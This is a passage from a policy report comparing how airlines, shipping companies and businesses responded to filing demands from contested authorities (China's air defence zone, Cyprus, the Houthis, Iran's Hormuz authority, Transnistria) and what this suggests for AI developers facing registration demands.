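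Taiwanese officials justified the decision on safety grounds. When asked whether the decision amounted to acknowledging Chinese sovereignty over disputed islands in the zone, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the aviation administration had acted for reasons of "professionalism, aviation safety and public interests". According to the Taipei Times (2013), the transport minister, Yeh Kuang-shih, told legislators that Taiwan was following ICAO rules and that China also had to send its flight plans to Taiwan. This reciprocity made it easier to describe the filings as an exchange between aviation authorities.

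Many legislators disagreed. One said the government might as well abolish its aviation administration and let China's do the work. The parties in the legislature jointly called on the government to protest and stop the filings, but the administration's director-general replied that sovereignty was not at issue.

Taiwan's decision shows that non-recognition does not by itself prevent filing, even between governments with rival claims to the same territory. It is weaker evidence of what a private company would choose, because an official body made the decision and sent the flight plans, so the airlines did not have to find wording acceptable to both sides or risk offending their own government. Taiwan's president at the time, Ma Ying-jeou, favoured closer relations with Beijing, and a government led by the opposition might have decided differently.

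### How many airlines complied

China soon claimed wide compliance. On 4 December its foreign ministry said that 55 airlines from 19 countries and three regions had reported flight plans (China Daily, *55 airlines report flight plans to China*, 2013). By 22 December its defence ministry had counted 56 airlines from 23 countries and 21,475 flights (China Daily, *China effectively monitors ADIZ in E China Sea*, 2013). That is roughly 700 flights a day, which seems plausible given OAG's estimate of total traffic.

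The count is a poor measure of how many airlines changed their behaviour, because some had always filed with China. Air India, for example, already sent plans for its Delhi–Tokyo flight, which crossed Chinese airspace. A Vietnam Airlines official said the airline had long submitted plans for flights through areas under Chinese air traffic control. The total also rose by only one between the two dates, even though Asiana and Korean Air both announced their compliance in that time. China may already have counted them because of their flights to Chinese cities.

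Thai Airways said it filed flight plans so that the Chinese authorities would know its flights were not hostile, and Malaysia Airlines called it normal to follow other countries' notices, according to eTurboNews' *Airlines except for Japan send flight plans to China*. DW's *Japan, US defy airspace zone* (2013) reported that Qantas said it would file, although Australia summoned China's ambassador to protest against the zone.

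| Home government | Position on the zone | Guidance to airlines | What the airlines did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 26 November | Rejected it | Stop filing on flights that only pass through | Japan Airlines and ANA stopped |
| South Korea, before 11 December | Rejected it | Do not file, after an early signal to file | Asiana did not file; reports on Korean Air conflict |
| South Korea, from 11 December | Rejected it | Decide for yourselves | Asiana and Korean Air filed |
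| United States | Rejected it | Follow foreign notices in general | United, American and Delta filed |
| Taiwan | Expressed grave concern | Comply; officials send the plans | Plans went to China |
| Australia | Protested | No known instruction | Qantas said it would file |

### What happened to those that did not file

Japan Airlines and ANA flew through the zone without notifying China and had no reported trouble. Chinese officials had repeatedly said that the zone would not affect normal airline flights, though they avoided saying that airlines could ignore the rules. In *ADIZ Update*, a study for a US congressional commission, Pilger (2016) found no reports that China had tried to apply the rules to the Japanese carriers' aircraft.

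In July 2015 Chinese controllers turned back a Lao Airlines flight from South Korea shortly after it entered China's air defence identification zone, which looked like enforcement of the zone's rules. China's defence ministry said the aircraft had no permission to fly over Chinese territory and that the decision had nothing to do with the zone. *China's Air Defense Identification Zone and Lao Airlines Flight QV916* (The Diplomat, 2015) points out that the route continued across eastern mainland China, which supports the ministry's explanation.

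The record is incomplete because China publishes no full account of how it enforces the zone, and an airline that received a radio warning might never have made it public. Pilger asked 14 airlines in the region about their experience, and only Malaysia Airlines replied. It said that it followed China's notice and that the zone had not affected its flights.

There is little evidence about later practice. Pilger cites an October 2015 press report that China had quietly stopped trying to enforce the zone actively. In June 2016, Selleck wrote that the zone was still in place and still advised operators to copy their flight plans to the two addresses. The demand had therefore outlasted any visible effort to enforce it, but neither source establishes how airlines respond to the demand today.

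### How much the instructions explain

Home governments' instructions are the best explanation for why some airlines filed flight plans with China and others did not. American and Australian carriers filed even though their governments rejected the zone. Airlines held back when their governments asked them to, and Asiana filed as soon as its government stopped asking. The comparison is imperfect because governments did not choose their instructions at random. Japan administered the disputed islands beneath the zone and had the most to lose if its airlines appeared to accept China's authority there.

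Japanese airlines probably followed Tokyo's instructions more readily because little was at stake. Filing revealed little, but refusing also carried little risk once China had said it would leave airliners alone, so the airlines could satisfy their own government without losing a route. If China had turned their aircraft back, they might have asked Tokyo to reconsider, or rerouted flights at their own expense. The episode therefore does not show how a company would choose between obeying its government and keeping access to a foreign market.

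An AI developer asked only to register its name and address would be in a similar position to these airlines, but one asked for technical documents would have its own reasons to refuse, even if its government did not object. Airlines had also long followed foreign notices, so filing was the obvious choice unless someone told them otherwise. AI developers have no equally settled practice.

### Two control centres over Cyprus

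An airline could send China a copy of its flight plan without disobeying any other controller, but over northern Cyprus, two control centres can give pilots conflicting instructions.

ICAO recognises the Cypriot government as the only air traffic authority in the Nicosia flight information region, which covers the whole island. The Turkish Cypriot authorities, whose lack of recognition was at issue in the Kıbrıs Türk Hava Yolları case, claim the northern part and run their own centre at Ercan airport. Only Nicosia's controllers may instruct aircraft passing through the region, but Ercan's also give instructions in its northern third, according to Greek Reporter's *Cyprus' Rival Air Traffic Controls Increase Risks, Says EU Report* (2017).

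Neighbouring control centres normally arrange the transfer of an aircraft between themselves. According to OPSGROUP, which advises flight crews, Nicosia and the Turkish centre in Ankara do not talk to each other, so pilots have to contact the next centre themselves. *Ankara and Nicosia FIR procedures* (2007), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, passed on an urgent reminder from ICAO that pilots coming from Turkish airspace must call Nicosia at least ten minutes before the boundary, and pilots flying the other way must call Ankara equally early. Aircraft not using airports in the area should avoid changing altitude where possible. ICAO's instructions give Ercan no role.

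IFALPA and the air traffic controllers' federation jointly issued new guidance in *Ankara-Nicosia FIR Boundary* (2023). IFALPA notes that its member associations in both Cyprus and Turkey helped to write it. Professional bodies could therefore agree on what pilots should do even though their governments had not settled who controlled the airspace.

Some pilots have nevertheless followed Ercan's instructions. FlightGlobal reported 461 incidents in 2009, and pilots accepted a change of altitude or heading from Ercan in about 50 of them. In one case Ercan told an aircraft to descend towards Beirut and switch to Beirut's radio frequency. The pilot obeyed, and Beirut's controllers assumed that Nicosia had released the aircraft. Nicosia could no longer reach it, although it was still well inside the Nicosia region.

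These figures cannot be used to calculate how often pilots comply with an unrecognised authority, because they leave out flights on which nothing went wrong. They are also poor evidence of airline policy, because some pilots may have followed Ercan's instructions by mistake. The head of Nicosia's control centre said pilots sometimes could not tell which station was contacting them or which was the lawful one.

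European aviation safety officials later judged the risk to be "at the limit of acceptability" and called for close monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation's regional branch has said that flights remain safe despite increased risks, according to Politis' *Flight Safety Foundation Condemns Turkish Military Flights in Nicosia FIR*. The branch was complaining about Turkish military flights that were not coordinated with Nicosia, so not all of the danger comes from rival instructions to airliners.

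In a February 2025 letter disclosed through FARA (2025), the American register of foreign agents, the Turkish Cypriot side complained that some aircraft had ignored Ercan's calls on the international emergency frequency. In 2026 the northern authorities issued a notice declaring a Greek Cypriot notice "null and void", according to Daily Sabah's *TRNC rejects Greek Cypriot air notice in Eastern Mediterranean*.

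Aircraft use Ercan despite ICAO's position. Newsday's *Cyprus making extra efforts to ensure air safety amid Turkish warplane incursions* reports 23,224 arrivals and departures in one year at an airport in the north. A crew landing there has to deal with local controllers, while one flying overhead can rely on Nicosia. Most notification duties are more like the flight plans that airlines also sent to China, since a company can usually send the same information to two rival authorities. An AI developer would face a conflict like the one over Cyprus only if the authorities also gave it incompatible orders, for example if one told it to withdraw a model and the other told it to keep the model running.

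## Shipping companies facing Houthi and Iranian demands

The Japanese airlines that stopped sending flight plans to China reported no trouble, and the airlines that kept sending them risked little beyond criticism. Shipping companies in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz have faced far greater risks. Iran and the Houthis, an armed movement that governs north-west Yemen without international recognition, have told ships to send them information before passing, and both have attacked ships. Other governments have warned these companies not to reply, and the United States has backed its warning about Iran with a threat of sanctions.

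### The Houthi clearance desk

The Houthis set up the Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center (HOCC) in February 2024, a few months after they began attacking ships off Yemen. It answers to their supreme military command, according to PortNews' *Yemen's Sanaa authorities say Bab el-Mandeb traffic at 96% of normal*. The centre announces which ships the Houthis will not let through and, on request, confirms that a particular ship may pass.

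PortNews' *Houthi-run HOCC issues new FAQ to assure safe commercial shipping* describes the procedure the centre published in August 2025. A company emails a "Safe Transit Coordination Request" at least two days before its ship enters Yemeni waters, and the centre replies within 24 hours of receiving a complete application. The crew should answer radio calls from the "Yemeni Armed Forces", meaning the Houthis' own forces, and keep on the ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts its identity, position and destination. The centre calls the request voluntary and charges nothing for it, in line with a rule in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea against charging foreign ships merely for passing through territorial waters.

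The attacks put pressure on companies to use this voluntary service. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C. A few weeks later they announced "sanctions" on 64 ships that they linked to Israel, some only because their owners had other ships calling at Israeli ports, according to Lloyd's List's *Houthis offer reassurance to ‘compliant’ vessels with Red Sea FAQs*. Filing could not protect a ship on that list, and might help the Houthis find it by telling the centre the ship's next port.

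Security analysts disagreed about how much a clearance helped other ships. Dirk Siebels of Risk Intelligence said the Houthis had always stated fairly specific criteria and chosen targets accordingly. Arran Kennedy of Control Risks replied that they had also attacked ships over "tenuous, outdated, or outright false" links to Israel. If Siebels is right, an unconnected ship gains little by filing a request because the Houthis would leave it alone anyway. If Kennedy is right, a request might correct a mistake in the Houthis' records, but no owner could rely on it.

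### Registering with a rival centre

In August 2025, the Yemeni recognised government's Maritime Affairs Authority in Aden urged ships not to engage with the HOCC. It warned that contact could create legal, security and sanctions risks, according to GAC Hot Port News' *Security advisory urges non-compliance with HOCC demands* (2025). Instead, it advised ships to register their voyages with UK Maritime Trade Operations and the Maritime Security Centre Indian Ocean, the British and EU naval reporting centres.

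A company that follows this advice gives much the same details to a body its own government trusts, so navies know where the ship is and can warn or help it. But the main reason to write to the HOCC is to tell the Houthis that a ship is harmless, and registering with the British does not do that. Registering with a rival centre can therefore serve the safety purpose of a filing without satisfying the authority that demanded it.

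Hindustan Times' *'All Crew Muslim'* reports that after the sinkings of July 2025, some ships added messages to their public AIS profiles, such as "All Crew Muslim" or a note that the crew and managers were Chinese. This let crews tell the Houthis about themselves without writing to them or acknowledging any office. Maritime security sources doubted that the messages helped, since the Houthis did their own research on ships.

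### Who writes to the Houthis

More companies began asking the Houthis for clearance after 20 July 2026, when the Houthis banned traffic to and from Saudi ports. The Wall Street Journal obtained emails to the HOCC, including one sent on 16 August for the Chinese container ship Zhong Cheng Chang Ling. The Houthis granted the ship a seven-day permit and told the crew to keep the ship's AIS on, according to NDTV's *Red Sea Ships Now Seek Houthis' Clearance By Email Before Sailing*.

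Besides giving a name and a route, the captain's message said that the ship's owner, managers and crew were all Chinese, denied any link with Israel, Britain or the United States, and promised to obey the ban on Saudi ports. Proto Thema's *Με email παίρνουν άδεια οι πλοίαρχοι από τους Χούθι* includes the message in Greek. The captain later told the newspaper that the ship's managers had instructed him to write as an extra precaution, although UA.News' *Ship captains contact Houthis over passage through strait* notes that international maritime bodies advise against doing so.

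PortNews' *China holds direct Houthi talks over Bab el-Mandeb tanker passage* summarises a Reuters report that Beijing also approached the Houthis directly. Six people familiar with the talks described them, but neither side has confirmed them publicly. At least four tankers carrying Saudi crude to China passed through Bab el-Mandeb in the days after the ban, two of them managed by the Chinese state group COSCO. Two tankers run by another operator turned back.

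It is unclear how many companies have written to the HOCC. Many avoid it because of the American terrorist designation, according to The Insider's *WSJ*, a Russian account of the Journal's findings. Traffic figures don't measure how many companies write to it. In September 2026 a port official in Houthi territory claimed that 85 ships had crossed in under 72 hours, nearly 96% of normal. That is about 28 a day, close to the 30 a day that Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded in July 2025 but far below the 79 a day of October 2023, before the attacks. His "normal" therefore excludes the many ships that now sail around Africa.

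### Iran's permit for the Strait of Hormuz

Iran is a recognised state, so the dispute in the Strait of Hormuz is about whether it may require permits there. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran restricted shipping through the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By late March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, was vetting ships. Operators sent details of their ownership, cargo and crew to intermediaries, who passed them to the IRGC's navy, according to Lloyd's List's *Tehran’s ‘toll booth’ system is now controlling Hormuz traffic*.

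In May Iran set up an office for this, the Persian Gulf Strait Authority (PGSA). The Indian Express's *Want to cross the Strait of Hormuz?* lists what applicants must enter on the PGSA's online form: the ship's name, flag, owner, manager and insurers, the cargo and its value, the departure and destination ports, and the crew's nationalities. They must apply at least 48 hours before reaching the strait. Under the PGSA's *General and Specific Terms and Conditions for Vessel Passage*, a permit covers one passage within five days, by a fixed route near Iran's Larak Island. The ship must also carry insurance that the PGSA has approved.

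Applicants must also declare that they "irrevocably waive any right to object, dispute, or challenge PGSA's decisions" on the permit. The waiver leaves companies little room to file without prejudice to their objections. China's 2013 demand for flight plans had no comparable clause.

In May, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rejected the new authority. Their letter, circulated by the UN's International Maritime Organization, told merchant ships not to engage with the PGSA or use its route, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gulf States Tell Ships Not to Use Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Route* (2026). The permit was therefore a contested rule for an Emirati company. It was less clearly contested for companies from China, India, Japan and South Korea, whose governments had arranged safe passage with Tehran, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence figures in an AFP report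 carried by SpaceWar.

### The American warnings

On 27 May the US Treasury sanctioned the PGSA for supporting the IRGC. The Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Maritime Extortion* warned that anyone who cooperated with the PGSA, including by paying tolls or "providing sensitive vessel information", might face sanctions.

*Sanctions Risks of Iranian Demands for Strait of Hormuz Passage* (2026), an alert that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) updated on 24 August, warned American and foreign companies that responding to Iranian information demands carried a sanctions risk "even if there is no associated payment". The first version, which OFAC issued on 1 May, focused on tolls and on asking Iran for guarantees of safe passage.

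The change mattered because Iran had waived its filing fees for 60 days under a memorandum that Washington and Tehran signed on 18 June. An owner could have argued that filing a free form gave Iran nothing of value. The August alert undercut that argument and added deals between governments to the list of possible disguised payments.

The insurance condition created a further risk. On 29 July the U.S. Treasury sanctioned two Iranian bodies that provide insurance for the strait, one of which issues the policies that the PGSA approves, according to its *Treasury Disrupts Iranian Regime’s Strait of Hormuz Extortion Network*. A company that obtained a permit on the PGSA's terms would therefore probably also be accepting a service from a sanctioned insurer.

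American companies fall under the usual ban on dealing with sanctioned bodies. The threat to foreign companies is less definite, because OFAC warned them of a risk without saying when it would act. OFAC also offered a rival place to report, as the Aden authority had done in the Red Sea, by giving telephone numbers and email addresses for US Navy desks. The desks could do more for a ship than a reporting centre can, because American forces were also helping ships through the strait.

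### Insurers set a stricter limit

Most shipowners insure their liabilities, such as oil spills and injuries to crew, through mutual insurers known as P&I clubs, and few ports or charterers will accept a ship without this cover. The clubs are themselves exposed to sanctions. Steamship Mutual's *Strait of Hormuz*, a guidance note for the club's members, quotes rules under which cover ends once a ship's employment becomes unlawful or sanctionable, and may end if there is only a risk of that. The club added that submitting vessel information to the PGSA might count as supporting the IRGC.

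Another club, West, responded to the August alert within a day. *Iran sanctions* (Paulson, 2026) strongly advised West's members not to engage with Iran's arrangements and reminded them that they had no cover for a voyage that risked putting the club in breach of sanctions.

An owner might therefore decline to send even a free form, despite believing that Washington would never pursue it for doing so, because it could lose its insurance over the risk alone. Insurance against war damage had been slightly less restrictive. In June a broker told Argus Media (*US sanctions will limit shipper engagement with PGSA*, 2026) that war policies barred ordinary ships from paying the IRGC but might not stop an owner from asking the PGSA for permission.

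Iran's own policy was a poor replacement for the club insurance an owner could lose by filing. It would cover detention, inspection and confiscation but not damage from weapons, according to state media cited in Lloyd's List's *Iran drafts Hormuz insurance scheme and launches Persian Gulf authority*. The owner would therefore be insured mainly against actions by Iranian officials.

### How many ships applied

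No neutral body has counted the applications. The best available figures come from Iran, the United States and companies that track ships.

| Period in 2026 | Ships dealing with Iran | Other evidence on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March to late March | 26 crossings by the vetted route; at least two ships paid, in yuan | No tracked crossings by the normal route after 15 March |
| Late April to 1 June | More than 300 applications, by the PGSA's count | Almost seven crossings a day before the US sanctions, just over three after |
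| 18 June to about 10 July | More than 200 ships coordinated with the PGSA, by its count | More than 800 ships used the southern route, by the US count |
| 22 to 25 November | No count of permits | 128 crossings with US help; three other crossings visible to trackers |

Some shipping sources did not believe the first claim. One, at an oil company, called the figure of 300 "one of their media plays". The figure works out at about seven applications a day, roughly equal to all the crossings the data firm Kpler was then recording. That is possible if many applicants were waiting or never sailed, but the figure is not a count of ships that crossed with permits. Argus Media's *Over 300 vessels engaged with Strait Authority* (2026) reports that some 77% of the applicants wanted to leave the Gulf. Many were probably trying to free ships that the war had trapped there.

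Kpler's figures show that daily crossings roughly halved after the American sanctions were announced, which suggests that the sanctions had an effect. But the figures cover only a few days in the middle of a war, and ships often cross with their transponders off, so owners may have kept sailing undetected instead of stopping.

The June and July figures are the best for comparison because ships had two usable routes and Iran was charging nothing. Iran wanted ships to apply to the PGSA and pass near Larak, while the United States promoted a southern route along the coast of Oman. If both governments' counts are right and no ship appears in both, about one ship in five dealt with the PGSA. However, the counts cover only roughly the same weeks, and a ship could have applied to Iran and then taken the southern route. Argus Media's *Iran says 200 ships sought Hormuz permits since June* (2026) reports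 that 14% of applicants were still waiting for permits. By the PGSA's own figures, only 79% of the ships that coordinated with it took its compulsory insurance, so it did not enforce its terms on every ship.

Payments are even harder to count. Argus Media says many ships paid a fee before the June waiver, but gives no number. According to Khaama Press' *Iran Exempts India, China from Hormuz Restrictions*, an Iranian lawmaker said in November that Iran charged Indian and Chinese ships, while people familiar with the matter told an Indian newspaper that India's government had not paid for ships whose passage it negotiated. Both statements could be true if the ships' owners paid.

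### Iran's list of non-compliant ships

In late August Iran began naming ships that had crossed without permission. *Iran Blacklists 46 Ships On Hormuz ‘Non-Compliant’ List* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the first list had 46 ships, which the PGSA threatened with fines, detention, seizure and confiscation on future passages. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Blacklists Ships Threatening Detention, Confiscation, and Fines* counted 45. An owner who wanted a ship removed had to write to the PGSA and explain, though OFAC had just warned companies not to answer it.

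The PGSA also threatened to list any ship that transferred cargo to or from a listed one. Tankers had been carrying oil out of the Gulf and transferring it to other ships outside, so that cautious owners did not have to send their ships in. *Iran's PGSA blacklist deepens Hormuz shipping concerns* (Argus Media, 2026) quotes a broker as saying that "the sting is in the STS condition", meaning the rule on these ship-to-ship transfers. In September the PGSA told owners that some charterers, the companies that hire ships, were trying to force them onto routes it had not approved, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz authority warns ship owners* (2026). Charterers may thus want a crossing more than the owners who bear its risk.

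Several ships were attacked before Iran listed them, and others were attacked afterwards. *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz authority says 3 Emirati tankers hit* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes the PGSA as saying that three tankers struck in the strait in late September were already on its list. Other owners could easily read the statement as a warning.

The list had grown to 266 ships by late November, including 26 tugboats that had served ships crossing without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran expands Strait of Hormuz blacklist to tugboats*. Ships still kept crossing along the Omani coast. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant ships, counted an average of 32 US-assisted crossings a day from 22 to 25 November, compared with 138 crossings of all kinds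 a day in 2025. The center also said that projectiles or other attacks had struck 17 tankers since the start of the month and that 218 ships lay idle east of the strait. On 24 November the Swedish Club, another insurer, urged owners to avoid the strait unless a voyage was essential, according to PortNews' *Swedish marine insurer urges ships to stay out of Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### Which companies filed

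Companies differed most clearly in how much they depended on American banks and Western insurers.

| Company | Exposure to US finance and Western insurance | Known or expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed oil and tanker companies | High; they usually pay in dollars | Brokers expected them to avoid the PGSA |
| Fleets linked to Gulf states | High, and home governments told ships not to engage | Ships of ADNOC, AD Ports, Bahri and Nakilat appeared on Iran's first list |
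| Chinese owners | Often lower; some can pay in yuan | At least one HOCC permit; Beijing negotiated with both authorities |
| Indian owners | Mixed | Delhi negotiated passage; some India-linked ships still appeared on the list |
| "Shadow fleet" tankers that carry sanctioned oil | Low | Sources thought them likelier to deal with the PGSA |

A ship's flag was a poorer guide to how it would be treated. One of the COSCO-managed tankers that passed the Houthis flew Singapore's flag, and the captain of the Zhong Cheng Chang Ling stressed the nationality of the ship's owners and crew. In June Iranian forces turned back a Hong Kong-flagged tanker, according to PortNews' *Iran forces ships to seek permits and insurance for Hormuz transits*.

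Cargo mattered in both places. The Houthis objected to trade with Saudi ports but cleared some Saudi oil bound for China, and the IRGC gave priority to oil when it vetted ships in March. Gas carriers featured prominently on Iran's first list, and liquefied natural gas tankers fell from 8% of the PGSA's applicants in spring to 2% in early summer. By then, more ships were entering the Gulf and a safer alternative route was available, so cargo may not explain the fall.

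These figures cannot show whether exposure to American finance explains who filed, because Chinese companies had less to fear from Washington and also a better chance of getting permission from Tehran or the Houthis. Qatar's case suggests that relations between governments matter independently. Qatar joined the letter against the PGSA in May, and ships of its company Nakilat appeared on the August list. By November Iran had exempted Qatari ships from its restrictions and charged them nothing, according to the lawmaker quoted in Shafaq News' *Iran exempts Iraq, three countries from Hormuz restrictions*. He described such exemptions as deals, each made for its own reason.

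### Why filings stay hidden

Companies that file have good reason to keep quiet about it. OFAC has told banks, insurers and other service providers to ask whom a ship coordinated with before crossing, so an owner that admits filing could lose its insurance or its bank. Iran publishes the names of ships that crossed without permission, but it publishes statistics on applicants without naming them. In March most companies with trapped ships told Lloyd's List that they would not engage with the IRGC even indirectly, yet security firms were also receiving many enquiries about how to do so.

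Known examples therefore probably come disproportionately from companies with little to lose, such as the owner of the Chinese ship whose captain spoke to the newspaper. A Greek owner with a London insurer might also have filed through an intermediary and never mentioned it. The official totals could be too high, because every applicant makes the PGSA look more like a working authority, and Washington similarly benefits from a high count for the southern route.

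The evidence on changes over time is less vulnerable to this problem. More companies wrote to the Houthis after the threat increased in July 2026, and visible traffic through Hormuz fell after the United States sanctioned the PGSA. Both changes are consistent with companies weighing the penalty for complying against the penalty for refusing.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could also be penalised whether or not it files a notification, as a Chinese developer would be if Beijing declared a European demand improper. The shipping cases suggest that the developer would first try to avoid the choice, such as by having its government negotiate or by reporting to an authority it trusts. It might also file without publicising it, in which case a public register could understate how many developers comply.

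Like shipping companies, AI developers depend on insurers, and they depend more heavily on cloud providers, banks and app stores. Any of these companies might forbid a filing by contract because it feared sanctions, even where no law clearly did. An authority could also put pressure on developers through these companies, much as Iran threatened tugboats and the ships that received cargo from listed tankers.

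The penalties in these cases were much harsher than those an AI developer is likely to face. By 17 November 2026 the International Maritime Organization had recorded 25 deaths of seafarers in the Hormuz region, according to UA.News' *Shipping chamber calls for no charges in the Strait of Hormuz*, whereas AI regulators can fine a developer or block its service. The American warnings against complying rest on terrorism and Iran sanctions, which have no counterpart for Taiwan or the EU. Many of the early applicants also had ships stuck in the Gulf, while a developer that objects to registering can switch off its service in that country within a day. The share of ships that applied to Iran is therefore no guide to the share of developers that would register in Taipei or Brussels.

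## Lasting arrangements between sides that do not recognise each other

The companies that wrote to the Houthis or to Iran's strait authority did so during a war, and many tried to hide it. Elsewhere, companies have for years filed openly with authorities that their own side does not recognise. Under dual-track arrangements, which require neither side to concede anything about status, goods cross the dividing line in Cyprus, factories in a breakaway part of Moldova export to the EU, Taiwanese chip companies obtain merger approvals from Beijing, and international inspectors visit nuclear sites in Taiwan. A looser arrangement in eastern Ukraine collapsed in 2017 after less than three years, so comparing it with the others can help test explanations of why they lasted.

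### Cyprus: a chamber of commerce issues the documents

When the Republic of Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, producers in the Turkish Cypriot north needed proof of origin to sell their goods in the south. The unrecognised northern authorities could not supply it, because the European Court of Justice had ruled in the 1994 Anastasiou case that EU countries must not accept their certificates.

Under the EU's Green Line Regulation, named after the line that divides Cyprus, the Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce, a business association older than the division, issues a document to accompany each shipment. The European Commission's *Twenty-second report on the implementation of Council Regulation (EC) No 866/2004* (2026) describes how the system worked in 2025. Goods qualify if they come entirely from the north or had their last substantial processing there. Each month the Chamber and the Republic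 of Cyprus both report the type, volume and value of the goods that received documents.

The Republic thus accepts a document from a trade association and does not have to treat the northern authorities as a government. Producers can prove the origin of their goods without applying to the Republic. The Commission words its report with similar care, calling the north the areas where the Republic's government "does not exercise effective control". It attributes northern statistics to "the Turkish Cypriot community" and puts quotation marks around "import permit" when describing northern paperwork.

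The Republic counted €14.4 million of goods crossing with these documents in 2025, 5.3% less than in 2024. The Chamber issued documents for €15.9 million, down 12.9%. Goods that received a document but never crossed could account for most of the difference. Each side keeps its own count, so neither has to trust the other's records, and the Commission can compare the two.

The Chamber's document certifies only where the goods come from, and trade often stalls where the Republic requires its own documents. Turkish Cypriot lorries over 7.5 tonnes may cross only with Republic-issued documents, such as roadworthiness certificates. Turkish Cypriot businesses cannot open bank accounts in the south, and banks on the two sides cannot transfer money to each other. No processed food of non-animal origin crossed in 2025, because the Commission and the Republic were still discussing which types to allow.

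The Commission has other outsiders do some of the checks. Experts from EU countries inspect potatoes and sample honey, and the inspection company Bureau Veritas checks halloumi producers throughout the island. But no potatoes or honey crossed in 2025. The report attributes the lack of honey sales to the honey's high price, so an accepted channel does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

Trade from south to north, which the regulation does not cover, came to only €1.5 million. The Turkish Cypriot side applies rules to this trade that broadly mirror the EU's, but also requires an import permit and charges value added tax a second time. By copying the rules, the northern authorities in effect claim an equal status that nobody has granted them. The two communities also exchange information on crime through "Joint Contact Rooms" linked to a committee under UN auspices. This exchange is more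 like AI incident reporting than customs paperwork is.

### Transnistria: one company in two registers

Transnistria, a strip of land along Moldova's border with Ukraine, has governed itself from Tiraspol since a short war in 1992. No member of the United Nations recognises it, not even Russia, which keeps troops there. Its companies nevertheless export to the EU, using papers issued by the Moldovan authorities in Chișinău.

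Moldova's government opened its company register to Transnistrian companies in 2005. In December of that year, Moldova and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would let Transnistria's exports through only with Moldovan customs documents. Ukraine postponed the start after the Transnistrian authorities objected, but began applying the rule in March 2006. The Transnistrian authorities called it an economic blockade. But Transnistria borders only Moldova and Ukraine, so a factory without Moldovan documents had no legal route to its foreign customers, and companies began to register with Moldova.

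Most Transnistrian companies that registered with Moldova chose a temporary form of registration, which let them stay registered in Tiraspol and outside Moldova's tax system. Chișinău could regard such a company as Moldovan with an incomplete status, while Tiraspol could treat its Moldovan registration as export paperwork. In 2023 Moldova changed its rules to use only the term "provisional registration", according to Moldpres' *New provisions for registering, terminating economic activity in Transnistrian region* (2023). The term is less neutral than it sounds, because the government said it aimed to bring the region's companies gradually into Moldova's economic space.

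The number of Transnistrian companies registered in Moldova rose from 1,354 in 2014 to 2,406 at the end of 2024, according to the Reintegration Policies Bureau's *2 406 economic agents from the Transnistrian region were registered*. The Government of Moldova's *2,478 economic agents from the Transnistrian region have been registered* gives the figure for the end of 2025 and notes that 2,012 of those companies had only temporary registration. By mid-2026 the total had reached 2,492, as Kalak reports in *Nearly 2,500 Transnistrian Companies Registered in Moldova*. Twenty years after the arrangement began, about four in five companies therefore still have only temporary registration, the weaker form.

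Registration gives companies access to certificates of origin, which can qualify their goods for lower tariffs abroad. Moldpres' *Increasing number of businesses from the Transnistrian region officially registered* counts 1,531 certificates in the first half of 2025, including 847 of the EUR.1 type used for preferential trade with the EU and some other partners. IPN's *2400 Transnistrian businessmen registered with the Public Services Agency* reports that exports to EU countries reached a record 83% in 2024, apparently of all the region's exports.

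### Moldova asks for more

Moldova has since added obligations to the arrangement. A new customs code took effect on 1 January 2024, and the region's companies now owe import duties but not yet value added tax or excise, according to Moldova 1's *Moldova closes trade loophole with Transnistria*. The customs service told InfoMarket that many companies filed declarations under the new rules on 2 January. By 8 September, 454 companies had filed declarations and paid 123.8 million lei (about $7 million), according to IPN's *Transnistrian entrepreneurs paid almost 124m lei customs duties into state budget*.

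IPN's *Customs Service* reports that the customs service claimed every company in the region had complied. Others would find this hard to check, because companies that stopped trading or smuggled their goods would not appear in the figures.

Tiraspol describes the duties as illegal. *Extension of state support measures for economic entities of the PMR* (2024), published by Transnistria's legislature, the Supreme Council of the PMR, says that companies now pay customs charges twice and puts the loss to "our state" at more than $9.7 million by November 2024. Moldova's customs revenue implies a similar sum for those months, so the two sides seem to agree on the amount but not on who had a right to it. Tiraspol responded by proposing another year of financial support for the companies, and did not order them to stop filing.

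It is less clear who bears the cost. In Radio Moldova's *Transnistria Trade*, the head of Moldova's chamber of commerce says that companies used to pay these duties to Tiraspol and now pay them to Moldova, which would leave them no worse off. But Tiraspol complains that companies pay twice. Both could be partly right if Tiraspol still charges its own duties but refunds some companies through its support measures.

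Customs duties paid by Transnistrian companies fell from 195.6 million lei in 2024 to 166.4 million in 2025, according to Moldova Live's *Last year, customs duties paid by Transnistrian economic agents decreased*. The region lost its Russian gas at the start of 2025 and much of its industry stopped for a time, which may explain the fall without any increase in evasion. The largest payers included Sheriff, the conglomerate that dominates the region's economy and much of its politics. A company so close to Tiraspol's leaders would be unlikely to pay Moldova openly if those leaders were determined to prevent it.

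Permits for goods with both civilian and military uses have caused a sharper dispute. Tiraspol says Moldova has blocked exports by three leading Transnistrian factories since August 2023. Moldovan officials reply that Tiraspol has "excessively politicized" the matter (Moldpres, *Moldova's Reintegration Policies Bureau makes specifications on procedure of authorization of exports*, 2023). By 2026 Moldovan agencies were also explaining tax law to the region's companies (Kalak, *Moldova explains new tax and customs rules to Transnistria businesses*). A company that agrees to a light registration therefore also gives the authority a way to demand more later.

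### A Taiwanese merger in Beijing

Taiwanese companies have accepted much heavier duties from Beijing. China's competition law requires companies above certain revenue thresholds to get approval before they merge, even if they are based abroad. In June 2016 two Taiwanese companies that package and test computer chips, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE) and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), agreed to combine under a new holding company. They applied to three competition authorities for approval.

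| Authority | Notification | Decision |
|---|---|---|
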